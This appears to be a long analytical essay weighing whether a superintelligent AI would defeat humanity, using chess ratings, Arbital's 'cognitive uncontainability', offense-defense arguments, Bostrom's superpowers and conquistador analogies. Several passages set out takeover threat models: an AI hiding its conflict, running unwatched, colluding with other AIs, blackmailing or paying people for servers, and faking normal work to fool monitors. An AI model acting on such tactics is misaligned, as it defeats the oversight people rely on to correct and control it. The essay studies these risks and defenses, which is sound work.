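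Ratings are easy to test when the gap between two players is ordinary. If Kasparov is rated 200 points above Mr. G, he should score about 15 in a twenty-game match. If he scored only 8, we would have strong reason to doubt the ratings, because a result that bad would come up less than once in a thousand such matches if they were accurate. Chess ratings also avoid the problem of the general who wins four battles and calls himself a genius. Four battles are too few to separate skill from luck, but chess players play hundreds of rated games, under the same rules, against opponents who have played hundreds more.

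### From Kasparov to superintelligence

Yudkowsky applied the argument to machines from the beginning. In another essay, he described a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes, a phrase quoted in *SEQ RERUN Expected Creative Surprises*, a forum notice for rereading the essay. In his later TED talk, he used chess as a direct analogy for war. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he tells the audience that he can't predict exactly how a conflict with a smarter AI would go for the same reason that he can't predict exactly how they would lose at chess.

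Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a general AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles saw no point in discussing the details of the fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that one can predict the winner without the details. Miles goes further and concludes that the details are not worth discussing, which would follow only if none of them could change the winner. titotal responded by beating Stockfish after starting the game with an extra queen.

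Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) uses a chess engine as its example instead of Kasparov. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". They consider it hard to predict which strategy a superintelligence would use against humanity or what technology it would invent, but easy to predict that it would win, just as anyone can be sure that Stockfish will beat a human without knowing its moves. The book's supplement adds that the actions of smarter AIs would be harder to predict but the results would be easier, because these AIs would more reliably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". The publisher's description of the book says that the conflict would not be close or especially interesting.

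The book extends the claim beyond what the chess comparison can support. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose even to an AI about as capable as a "moderately genius human", because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without breaks. Those may be good reasons, but they are about numbers and speed. People expect Stockfish to win because it is more skilled than its opponents, and the AI described here would be no more skilled than the best humans.

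### What the forecast needs

Yudkowsky says that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. The drive also depends on the friend's goal, since a good driver who secretly wanted him to miss the flight would not get him there on time. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would have strange goals, as hard to foresee from its training as the peacock's tail was from the rules of evolution. They can then predict that it would get what it wanted, but not what that would be, and the first prediction alone is not enough to tell whether to worry.

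The usual way to fill the gap is instrumental convergence, the claim that power would be useful for almost any goal. Thorstad disputes this claim, but someone defending only the power premise can avoid the dispute by assuming a conflict and asking who would win. Even then, the conflict would be less simple than chess, where Kasparov can win only if Mr. G loses. An AI might get most of what it wanted by bargaining or by leaving people alone, or it might gain control of some things and not others. Anyone who forecasts that "the AI wins" needs to specify which of these outcomes would count as winning.

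A counterpart to the chess rating is harder to find. The odds against titotal come from a long record of chess games, and nobody has a record of contests between AI and humanity. The nearest substitute is performance at other tasks, which may not carry over. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of the book, notes that the AI in the book's story, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start and goes on to take over the world. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, and humans are still in charge. That is weak evidence about takeover, since there is no sign that Claude was attempting one, but it does show that an AI can help settle a problem of that difficulty without anyone learning how it would fare in a contest with humanity.

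One can also define superintelligence so that it includes the gap in ability. Kraus quotes the book's description of a superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively", and an AI that planned and strategized better than all of humanity together would surely be a formidable opponent. But then the forecast applies only to machines that fit the description, and someone has to find out whether a particular machine does.

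In Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player named Mr. Humman loses to a visiting master, Mr. Assi, and insists that nobody at the top of the game is really better than anyone else. A neighbor, Tessa, replies that other masters might find weaknesses in Mr. Assi's play, but that doesn't mean Mr. Humman could. Even the chess engine Stockfish has blind spots. A reader of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* mentions very long chess puzzles that people can solve and engines cannot, because there are too many branches to search. Such blind spots don't help an amateur in an ordinary game. So pointing out that an AI would have weaknesses is not enough to refute the forecast that it would win. Its opponents would have to find a weakness in time and know how to exploit it.

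Chess also has rules that neither player can change, so Mr. G cannot bring in friends to help him or switch off Kasparov's lights. A conflict with an AI would have few such rules, and it isn't obvious which side that would help. titotal, who is skeptical of the chess argument, grants that secret information, new technology and betrayal favor the more intelligent side. But people can make new rules as well. Kraus suggests that companies could guard their models better, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check an AI's memory and messages for signs of a plot. Whichever side gains more, a rating earned under one set of rules becomes a less reliable guide, and sometimes a useless one, when the rules change.

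The forecast that Kasparov will win also assumes that both players start with the same pieces. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, a forum essay comparing narrow AI with general AI, points out that the chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only when the sides started level. A rogue AI might begin with no army and depend on people for electricity and computers. Kraus adds that it might face billions of other capable AIs as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity would not know how to keep those AIs on its side, and that they might collude with one another. Kraus answers that aligning them may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and that alignment need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

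One of titotal's readers argues against counting on that head start. Chess players know when the game has begun, but a superintelligence would hide the fight until it had made sure of winning. If so, it could use its skill to choose its starting position. But it would have to be good at deception before it had gained anything else, while running on machines that its opponents own and can inspect.

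In the book's story, Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus says that such a run of successes is far from guaranteed. If an AI had to clear ten independent obstacles and had a 90 percent chance at each, it would clear them all only 35 percent of the time. This calculation applies only if the AI can't go around any of the obstacles. On the drive to the airport, Yudkowsky can go around a closed street, but he can't avoid a bridge that every route crosses. Anyone who wants to stop an AI should therefore look for things it would need whatever its plan was, such as electricity, computers, and a long enough period without being noticed.

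### Coins and thermostats

A process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable result without being intelligent, so it might seem that Yudkowsky has found nothing special about intelligence. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, but a million tosses will almost certainly give between 498,500 and 501,500 heads. A ball in a pinball machine bounces unpredictably, but gravity still brings it to the hole at the bottom.

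The forecast for the coins comes from adding up the forecasts for the single tosses, each of which has a 50 percent chance of heads. But Yudkowsky can't derive a win for Kasparov from his forecasts of the moves, because he would guess the same moves for Mr. G. He has to add the fact that Kasparov is trying to win and is better at it.

The difference also shows when somebody interferes. If someone replaces half of the coins with ones that land heads 60 percent of the time, the expected number of heads rises from 500,000 to 550,000, and nothing brings it back down. But if the city closes a bridge, the friend takes another route and still gets to the airport.

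This answers the coin-flip objection, but a better objection is that a room thermostat set to 20 degrees also passes both tests. Nobody can predict when it will turn the heating on without knowing the weather and how many people are in the room, yet the temperature stays close to 20 and returns there after someone opens the door for a minute. A stable result from unpredictable actions is a sign that something is controlling the result, but that something may be as simple as a thermostat, which is not intelligent.

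Yudkowsky could accept this. He says that "intelligence" is too narrow a word and prefers "optimization process", which includes natural selection. The thermostat and the friend differ in how much interference each can deal with. If someone opens every window in January, the thermostat will keep the heating on while the room freezes, but a person would shut the windows. The power premise depends on how an AI would cope with determined people trying to stop it, which we can't learn from the predictability of thermostats, drivers and chess champions.

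### Whether anyone can predict new knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, building on the work of Karl Popper, argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would require having already made it. Some of his followers conclude that forecasts of what a superintelligence would do are prophecy rather than prediction, since both its victory and humanity's defense would depend on discoveries nobody has made.

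Defenders of the risk argument point out that people can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game even though he comes up with ideas his opponents have never thought of. A Deutschian can reply that those ideas are a small amount of new knowledge in a narrow and very familiar field. Experienced novelists who have not worked out a whole plot can likewise predict that they will finish the book, because they and others have finished many. Such confidence is less justified when people know less about how a process works, and nobody has watched a superintelligence at work.

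The reply is right about where Yudkowsky's confidence comes from, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. If nobody can predict which discoveries a superintelligence would make, nobody can predict that people would discover a defense in time either. Applied consistently, the argument rules out confidence that humanity would win as well as confidence that it would lose.

Deutsch's followers also hold that human minds are universal, so that a person can in principle have any idea that any mind can have. An AI might then think faster than people, but no more deeply. This resembles Kruel's claim that people are Turing complete, which Tessa attacks in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. By that reasoning, she says, a vacuum-tube computer from 1945 would be as intelligent as a person. She adds that an immortal human could do a large language model's calculations with pen and paper and still not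 understand what the model was reasoning about. Deutschians may object that they mean the ability to understand explanations, which a 1945 computer lacked.

Anyone who argues that all human minds are universal would still have to explain why Kasparov beats Mr. G and Mr. Humman, whose minds would be just as universal as his. Given enough years, Mr. Humman could perhaps learn everything Kasparov knows about chess, but he can't do it before his next move. Even if both players' minds are universal in this sense, one player can still lose every game they actually play.

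### What carries over from chess

People can reliably predict that Kasparov will beat a weaker chess player without predicting his moves, or that a taxi driver will reach the destination without predicting the route. The magic objection relies on the premise that a forecast of defeat is empty if nobody can describe how the defeat would happen. That premise fails as a general rule because it would rule out these forecasts too.

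But Yudkowsky could be confident that Kasparov would win because Kasparov had already played many games against strong opponents. For AI, the comparison assumes that there will be a large gap in skill and that this kind of skill decides the conflict. Those are the assumptions that Davis, Patel, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, so a defender who answers them by pointing to Stockfish only repeats the claim. The defender needs evidence from contests more like the one in question, such as tests of whether AI systems can deceive the people who monitor them, break into well-guarded computers, or keep control of money and equipment that someone is trying to take back.

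## The argument from means nobody has thought of

The unknown-means argument is that a superintelligence in conflict with people would win by a method nobody can now name. Unlike Kasparov, whose most surprising chess moves still had to be legal, it would not be limited to moves people know about. Critics find this argument the most magical part of the case for superintelligence risk.

The most careful version comes from Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable in this sense depends on the observer and the field of action, not on whether the agent can be locked up. For example, a strong chess program is uncontainable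 to a novice on the board but easily containable off it, because the novice knows that the program will not tip the board over.

### Not finding a strategy, and not recognizing one

The weak form of the argument is that we would not have found the agent's strategy ourselves. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict all of them. Afterward, though, a commentator can usually show why a surprising move worked, and a club player can follow the explanation.

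Surprise of this kind is poor evidence of power. Yudkowsky points out that an AI less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching where they seldom look. *Rich domain*, a companion page, mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by blind variation and selection. It was supposed to produce a clock circuit but wired its transistors into a radio instead. Nobody would call the program smarter than the engineers, even though they had not thought of that.

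In the strong form, the agent knows facts that we don't, and we would not recognize its strategy as a good one even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a plan to bring in river water and run it over surfaces near the rooms, even if they hadn't thought of it themselves. A sketch of an air conditioner, however, would show a closed loop of pipe, partly indoors and partly outdoors, with a fluid circulating through it and a machine that compresses the fluid. Because no ice or cold water goes in, a sensible medieval builder would conclude that the device does nothing.

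The builder can see every part and lacks the facts that connect them:

- Squeezing a gas heats it. The machine can therefore make the fluid hotter than the summer air outside, so that heat flows out of the pipe and the fluid condenses.
- A liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure on it is lower. Once the fluid has passed through a narrow valve into the indoor pipe, it boils well below room temperature and draws heat from the room.
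- An electric current can turn a motor, which keeps the squeezing going.

The builder probably knows that wet skin feels cold as it dries, which is part of the second fact. But that experience doesn't suggest that the same small amount of fluid could evaporate indoors, condense outdoors, and repeat the cycle all summer. Without the missing facts, the builder has no reason to expect cold air, even with a perfectly accurate drawing.

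Standing beside a working air conditioner for a minute would change the builder's mind. So the strong form is about judging plans, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to stay safe by checking beforehand whether a smarter agent's plan could work.

### Rich domains and narrow ones

Both forms depend on the domain of action. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that its possible strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for us to find all the best ones, and that what we know of its workings does not let us easily set absolute bounds on what can happen in it.

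Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition, since a person can learn perfect play in an afternoon. Chess, considered only as a game, has far too many positions to search, but its rules still keep each bishop on squares of the color it started on.

A chess game between two people in a room is much richer. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee, or switching pieces while nobody is looking. The page claims that almost every real problem is like this, because most things in the world affect many others. To make "almost" precise, it proposes assigning a probability of at least one in three to any superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are about as limited as saying whether a mathematical statement follows from fixed axioms.

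The case for the strong form relies on domains that are complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is a good candidate, since illusions, hypnosis and mania all surprised the people who first studied them. The case also draws on history, since people in the 11th century could not have anticipated the 21st, although they had the same kind of brain as we do. It would be quite a coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

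People understand other domains well enough to rule out some outcomes without trying every method. No mixture of ordinary chemicals will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around an atom but leave its nucleus alone, and a lead nucleus has 82 protons while a gold nucleus has 79.

The example also shows how to misuse a limit. Physicists have used particle accelerators to knock protons out of lead nuclei, which made traces of gold, far too little to make anyone rich. Turning lead into gold was therefore possible, by a means no alchemist could have named. Anyone who relies on a limit has to check whether it rules out the result or only one way of getting there.

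Some evidence counts against means nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper on how fast AI might improve itself, that if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why we see no sign of anyone else in the universe. Likewise, the absence of time travelers is a reason to doubt that any superintelligence will find a way to visit the past. This reasoning works only for powers whose use would be visible to us, so it doesn't count against a new way of deceiving people.

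### Feats that already look like magic

In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Expertium draws examples from living people instead of past centuries. Expertium grants that no amount of intelligence overrides the laws of physics, but observes that people call things magic that are well within those laws. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, correctly identified a picture of plain blue sky as taken in Indonesia. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of floors and windows in the buildings. Expertium argues that if human brains can do this, a superintelligence should be able to do things that surprise us far more.

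Readers pointed out that the video of Rainbolt collects his best guesses, that he attributes his skill largely to practice, and that dozens of players are better. They also noted that a camera can do the remembering part of Wiltshire's feat, and one added that acquiring a few such abilities would not make anyone "god emperor". A more serious problem is that both men are extraordinary at one narrow thing, so their abilities are little guide to what general intelligence would bring. A defender replied that a machine might have all such abilities at once, each at the level of the best human, and could run many copies of itself. Such a machine would be formidable, but as another reader objected, the reply assumes most of what the examples were supposed to show.

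In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), Scott Alexander tested an AI on GeoGuessr, the game Rainbolt plays. He begins with a chimpanzee that feels safe up a tree because it cannot imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Skeptics, he says, answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can imagine things they cannot build. We tell stories about starships though we have none, so on this view perhaps nothing would baffle us as a helicopter baffles a chimpanzee.

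Alexander showed OpenAI's model o3 five pictures, after removing hidden data that might reveal where they were taken. Four were old personal photos that were not online. The model located a patch of rocks in Nepal to within a few miles. Its guess for a featureless plain on the Texas–New Mexico border was in the right region, about 110 miles off. For a brown rectangle of river water, o3 ranked the correct answer, the Mekong, fourth, then moved it to first when Alexander said the picture dated from 2008. It got the locations of a college dorm room and a close-up of a lawn wrong.

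The reasons o3 gave were mostly about vegetation, the color of sky and water, and types of rock. Alexander thought it had jumped to the Texas plain on too little evidence, but a person could understand these clues, and he was slightly calmer afterward. In Yudkowsky's terms, this was an example of the weak form, because people could not have found the answer but could more or less follow it once they had it. o3 is an early-2025 model, so its misses don't show what newer models would miss.

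The skeptics' point about starships applies better to results than to means. A medieval storyteller could easily have imagined a palace that stayed cool all summer, but imagining it would not have helped them understand the sketch of the air conditioner. Still, people who can imagine a result can sometimes guard against it without knowing how an enemy would achieve it.

### From unknown strategies to a decisive one

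The unknown-means argument does support one conclusion, that being unable to think of a way to do something is weak evidence that there is none. If a company announces that it has listed and blocked every way its AI could get money, the argument gives a good reason to doubt that the list is complete. That doubt should grow with the AI's ability and with the richness of the domain.

But people often use the argument to predict that a superintelligence would defeat us, and the same reasoning would support a prediction that it could achieve any other goal. "It is far smarter than we are, so it would find a way" would equally show that a superintelligence could abolish death within days, or that a friendly one could protect everyone from all the unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He writes that the argument seems impossible to defeat,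 which would make it "insensitive to reality", and that he is not sure how people in a world without important unknown means could find out that they lived in one. He also denies that the argument justifies certainty that a mind slightly smarter than a human would take over the universe in five seconds, and he says his wider case is supposed to stand without it.

He does give a reason to think ignorance favors the smarter side. Unknown facts about the world may include wonderful opportunities and also terrible ones, such as a contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. A superintelligence would avoid the terrible ones and look for the wonderful ones, so the unknown should, on average, raise our estimate of what it can achieve.

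This holds for options the agent can judge correctly before committing to one. An agent that ranks a thousand untested plans and takes the top one will tend to choose a plan it has overrated, because overrating a plan raises its rank. The agent could allow for this or test the plans first, but tests take time and somebody may notice them.

Even if useful unknown strategies exist, that does not say how likely any of them is to be decisive. Suppose there are *n* of them, and each has an independent chance *p* of being enough to defeat all opposition. The chance that at least one is enough is

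1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a thousand independent strategies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, it is 0.1 percent. Nobody knows how many strategies there are or how likely each is to work, and the chances are surely not independent. If people turn out to be hard to fool, every strategy that relies on fooling them becomes less likely to work. Arbital's one-in-three figure does not help here, because it is the probability that we cannot hold the machine's options in our minds, not the probability that one of those options would win.

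Economists who study decisions have met the same difficulty. According to *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), standard models assign probabilities to a finite list of possible states of the world, and a real surprise is not on the list. Assigning it a probability of zero does not help, because a person has to think of something before she can call it impossible.

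*Unintended Consequences* (2026) offers a way to reason anyway. It models a person who suspects that her picture of the world is incomplete but cannot say what is missing. (If she could, she would just add it.) For each action *a*, she estimates the chance ξ(*a*) that it will lead to something unforeseeable. Separately, she guesses a value *v*\* for learning something unforeseeable, whatever it turns out to be. The action is then worth

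ξ(*a*)·*v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*))·*E*(*a*),

where *E*(*a*) is its expected value on the outcomes she can foresee. Say that building a powerful AI looks worth 10 on those outcomes, and she sees a 30 percent chance of a surprise. If she values the surprise at −100, building the AI is worth −23. If she values it at +100, it is worth 37. The unknown-means argument is a reason to raise ξ. It cannot settle *v*\*, which decides whether she should be afraid.

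The comparison between centuries has a similar gap. In *Cultural accumulation*, Grace considers a claim she had heard, that some people alive today would have a chance of taking over the world if sent back perhaps a thousand years. She found it implausible. Such a traveler would know many things that nobody in the 11th century could recognize as useful. But to build even an air conditioner, the traveler would need a refrigerant, electricity, and someone able to make a gas-tight compressor. A superintelligence might be much better at working out the missing steps, but it would still have to complete them.

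### Unknown means on both sides

Defenders can discover things too. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with quietly spreading biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even aging by 2029.

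Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5, which multiply to 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so with these measures each person would infect one other or fewer on average, and an outbreak could not grow. The numbers are rough guesses, but air filters remove germs without anyone having to identify them first, so they would work against many diseases that nobody has thought of.

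*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* puts the point in logical terms. An attacker needs to find one weakness, while a defender has to make sure there are none. Instead of finding weaknesses one at a time, the defender can sometimes use a general countermeasure to remove a whole class of them, as when programmers prove mathematically that a piece of software cannot fail in certain ways. But the essay's main thesis is that defenders will need broadly all the capabilities of the AI they are defending against, so a weak AI could not protect people from a strong one.

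A general countermeasure also covers only the class of threats it was built for. Buterin concedes that his biological defenses would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that a drone attack could succeed as suddenly and cleanly as the scenario requires. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that an attacker who wins in any one sufficient domain can bring down defenses in all the others, and that defenders must obey laws that the attacker can ignore.

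Buterin applies the scenario's assumption of great intelligence to computer defense. The scenario imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he argues, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. This is a fair demand for consistency, as long as some of those copies are working for the defenders. Kokotajlo replied in the forum thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* by inviting Buterin to write his own scenario, and predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining how the defenders' tools get built.

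Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that much also depends on how quickly the leader pulls away. If both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, a side that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. Faster-than-exponential growth widens the gap. If each side's ability grows at a rate proportional to its square, the same 10 percent lead becomes an elevenfold lead by the time the trailing side is ten times as capable as it was at the start. In the worst case, one side finds what Buterin calls a "magic leap", such as a way to multiply its computing power by a hundred, and uses it to reach the next discoveries before anyone else. He accepts that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up.

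## Enough advantage instead of unlimited power

Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that a superintelligence could do practically anything. Defenders of the risk argument reply that it would only have to do enough to win, and that opponents with obvious limits often win. The Mongols could not have cured the plague or built a telescope, but they still took Baghdad in 1258.

An omnipotent AI could achieve every goal, but the power premise requires only that an AI be able to achieve one outcome, the disempowerment of humanity. At least one route to that outcome has to be physically possible, and the AI has to find and complete it before people stop it. A proof that nobody can build self-replicating nanobots would show that no AI could be omnipotent, but it would leave open every route to disempowerment that doesn't use nanobots.

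Naming a feat that no mind could perform does little to refute the risk argument. A critic has to show that every route to taking control fails, or find a step that all the routes share and that people can block. Impressive feats do little to support the argument either, because an AI might cure cancer and still have no way to take control from the people who own its computers.

When every takeover plan depends on the same step, the chance of completing that step can matter more than the number of plans. Suppose any takeover requires an AI to run unwatched for a month, and the AI has a 30 percent chance of managing this. If it does, it can try three independent plans, each with a 50 percent chance of success. Its overall chance of success is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 26 percent, and a hundred more plans could not raise it above 30 percent.

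### How much is decisive

Bostrom's 2014 book defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other things, big enough for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would matter most to an AI seeking control:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
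- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for paying for everything else

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that could break into any one intelligence agency, but could not get past all the world's security experts working together, would not have the hacking superpower. This strict definition makes it easy to believe that an AI with all six superpowers would win, but harder to believe that anyone will build one. Bostrom answers that an AI could start with one or two and use them to acquire the rest. For instance, an AI that was good enough at AI research could give itself social skills.

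Even in hindsight, people disagree about which leads were decisive. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States may have had a decisive advantage just after 1945, while it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities to atomic bombs might only have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard.

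The researcher Kaj Sotala thinks an AI could be dangerous enough to worry about without having a decisive advantage, which would let it dominate the world. For example, an AI that killed everyone in an attack that also destroyed itself would never have had a decisive advantage, because it would dominate nothing afterward. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala therefore defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious harm worldwide and ten million or more deaths.

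An AI could have such an advantage without being a superintelligence. It would need only what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, and could be bad at everything else. The skill it would need depends on the defenses it faces, and some destruction takes no unusual intelligence, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

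Lowering the threshold also weakens the conclusion. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800. Covid-19 killed more people, and governments, armies and companies stayed under human control. Sotala suggests that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make planning harder, so the next AI to escape control would do more damage. This is plausible but needs its own evidence.

Sotala also questions the usual assumption that a hostile AI would wait until it was sure of winning. If it had a 10 percent chance of success today, but expected only a 5 percent chance next year because a rival AI was catching up, it would do better to act today. Such attempts would usually fail, perhaps after killing a great many people, but they would give the survivors a warning.

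An AI also might not have to fight for its resources. Its makers might put it in charge of a corporation because that is profitable. Or it might officially only give advice, but have been right so often that no manager dares to overrule it. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) lists this kind of gradual handover as one of four routes to a decisive advantage, and adds that an AI that gained power gradually might still find a way to leap ahead later.

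### A million times faster

In its 2015 reply to Davis, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) denies that Bostrom ever said intelligence could be infinite or bring omnipotence. MIRI argues that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has important limits, and that an AI could have the same kind of advantage over people. Bostrom makes the comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

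MIRI attributes the human advantage to "intelligence and accumulated knowledge". Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob suggests that the knowledge may account for most of the advantage.

MIRI's argument relies more on speed. Bostrom argued that a machine could in principle think at least a million times as fast as a brain. Light travels more than a million times as fast as a nerve signal, and transistors already switch more than a million times as often as neurons fire. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a brain would do about 114 years of thinking in an hour (MIRI says about 115), some 2,700 years in a day, and about 250,000 years in three months.

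These numbers are about what physics allows. Nobody has built a machine that does a scientist's thinking at anything like that speed. If someone did, Davis's remark that running faster only saves time would not be reassuring, because MIRI is worried about exactly that saving of time.

But a footnote in MIRI's reply concedes, as Kelly would later argue, that some discoveries have to wait for large equipment. In that case, it adds, people would find it easier to monitor and regulate the AI's progress. The effect is easy to calculate. Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes to thinking, and *s* the factor by which thinking speeds up. The whole project then speeds up by

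1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If thinking takes up 90 percent of a ten-year weapons program, thinking a million times as fast still leaves a year of building and testing. If thinking takes up 99 percent, about five weeks remain. A speed advantage is therefore most alarming in work like hacking, where there is little to build.

MIRI also imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. Such a person could conceivably gain dominant wealth and power. In *Cultural accumulation*, Grace doubted the prospects of a similar traveler, but hers brought only knowledge. An AI would be more like Grace's traveler, since it would have to get somebody to make whatever it invented.

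Davis notes that elephants do not dominate mice despite having bigger brains. MIRI replies that the differences between animal brains have little in common with the advantages a machine could have. That is a fair answer, but if comparisons between species are a poor guide to machines, then the human victory over chimpanzees and other apes is also weak evidence that machines would defeat humans.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

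Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and no more. He leaves aside why they might want to overthrow humanity, but argues that if they did want to, their numbers could be enough for them to succeed.

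Karnofsky bases his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If the training lasted a year, the same computers could then run about 300 million copies at once. That is around 6 percent of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

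The result depends entirely on the ratio of the two assumed quantities. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power to do a person's work, there would be about 3 million copies, roughly the population of Madrid. This is plausible because AI models that reason at length before answering need more computing power.

Karnofsky offers another comparison in reply to people who say that software cannot fight. If a planet of highly skilled people, about as many as live on Earth, set out to destroy our civilization using only the Internet, we would be right to worry, even though none of them could touch us. He admits that our ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs. But they might persuade, blackmail or pay people to rent servers for them, or fake the signs of normal work while doing something else.

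Karnofsky also assumes that AIs owned by different companies and governments would cooperate against their owners, the kind of collusion that Kraus thinks people could prevent. Hundreds of millions of AIs would have to keep a conspiracy secret while running on their opponents' computers, and human conspiracies usually leak long before they get that large. Copies of one model might trust each other more easily than people do, but anyone who learned how to catch one copy would have a good chance of catching the rest.

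Becoming rich enough would also be difficult. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. Christiano thought governments were much more likely to seize such a firm's assets by force than the firm was to start stealing the world's resources. Another reader objected that a team would not need half the economy if it took the right part, such as the armies.

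A billion dollars is now a small budget for an AI company, and one that spent a hundred billion would start with a hundred times the resources. Christiano also described how a small player could jump ahead. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a rapid change.

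### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have sometimes beaten much larger ones. In a 2020 essay for the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo describes three cases from a single generation of Spanish and Portuguese history.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace. A revolt drove Cortés out, but he captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised peace, seized the emperor at a meeting, and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

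Kokotajlo thinks that luck or genius can't explain three such conquerors from the same corner of Europe. Better weapons helped, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they or their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. If so, an AI might take over with technology only somewhat better than everyone else's and an advantage in strategy and diplomacy about as large as Cortés's.

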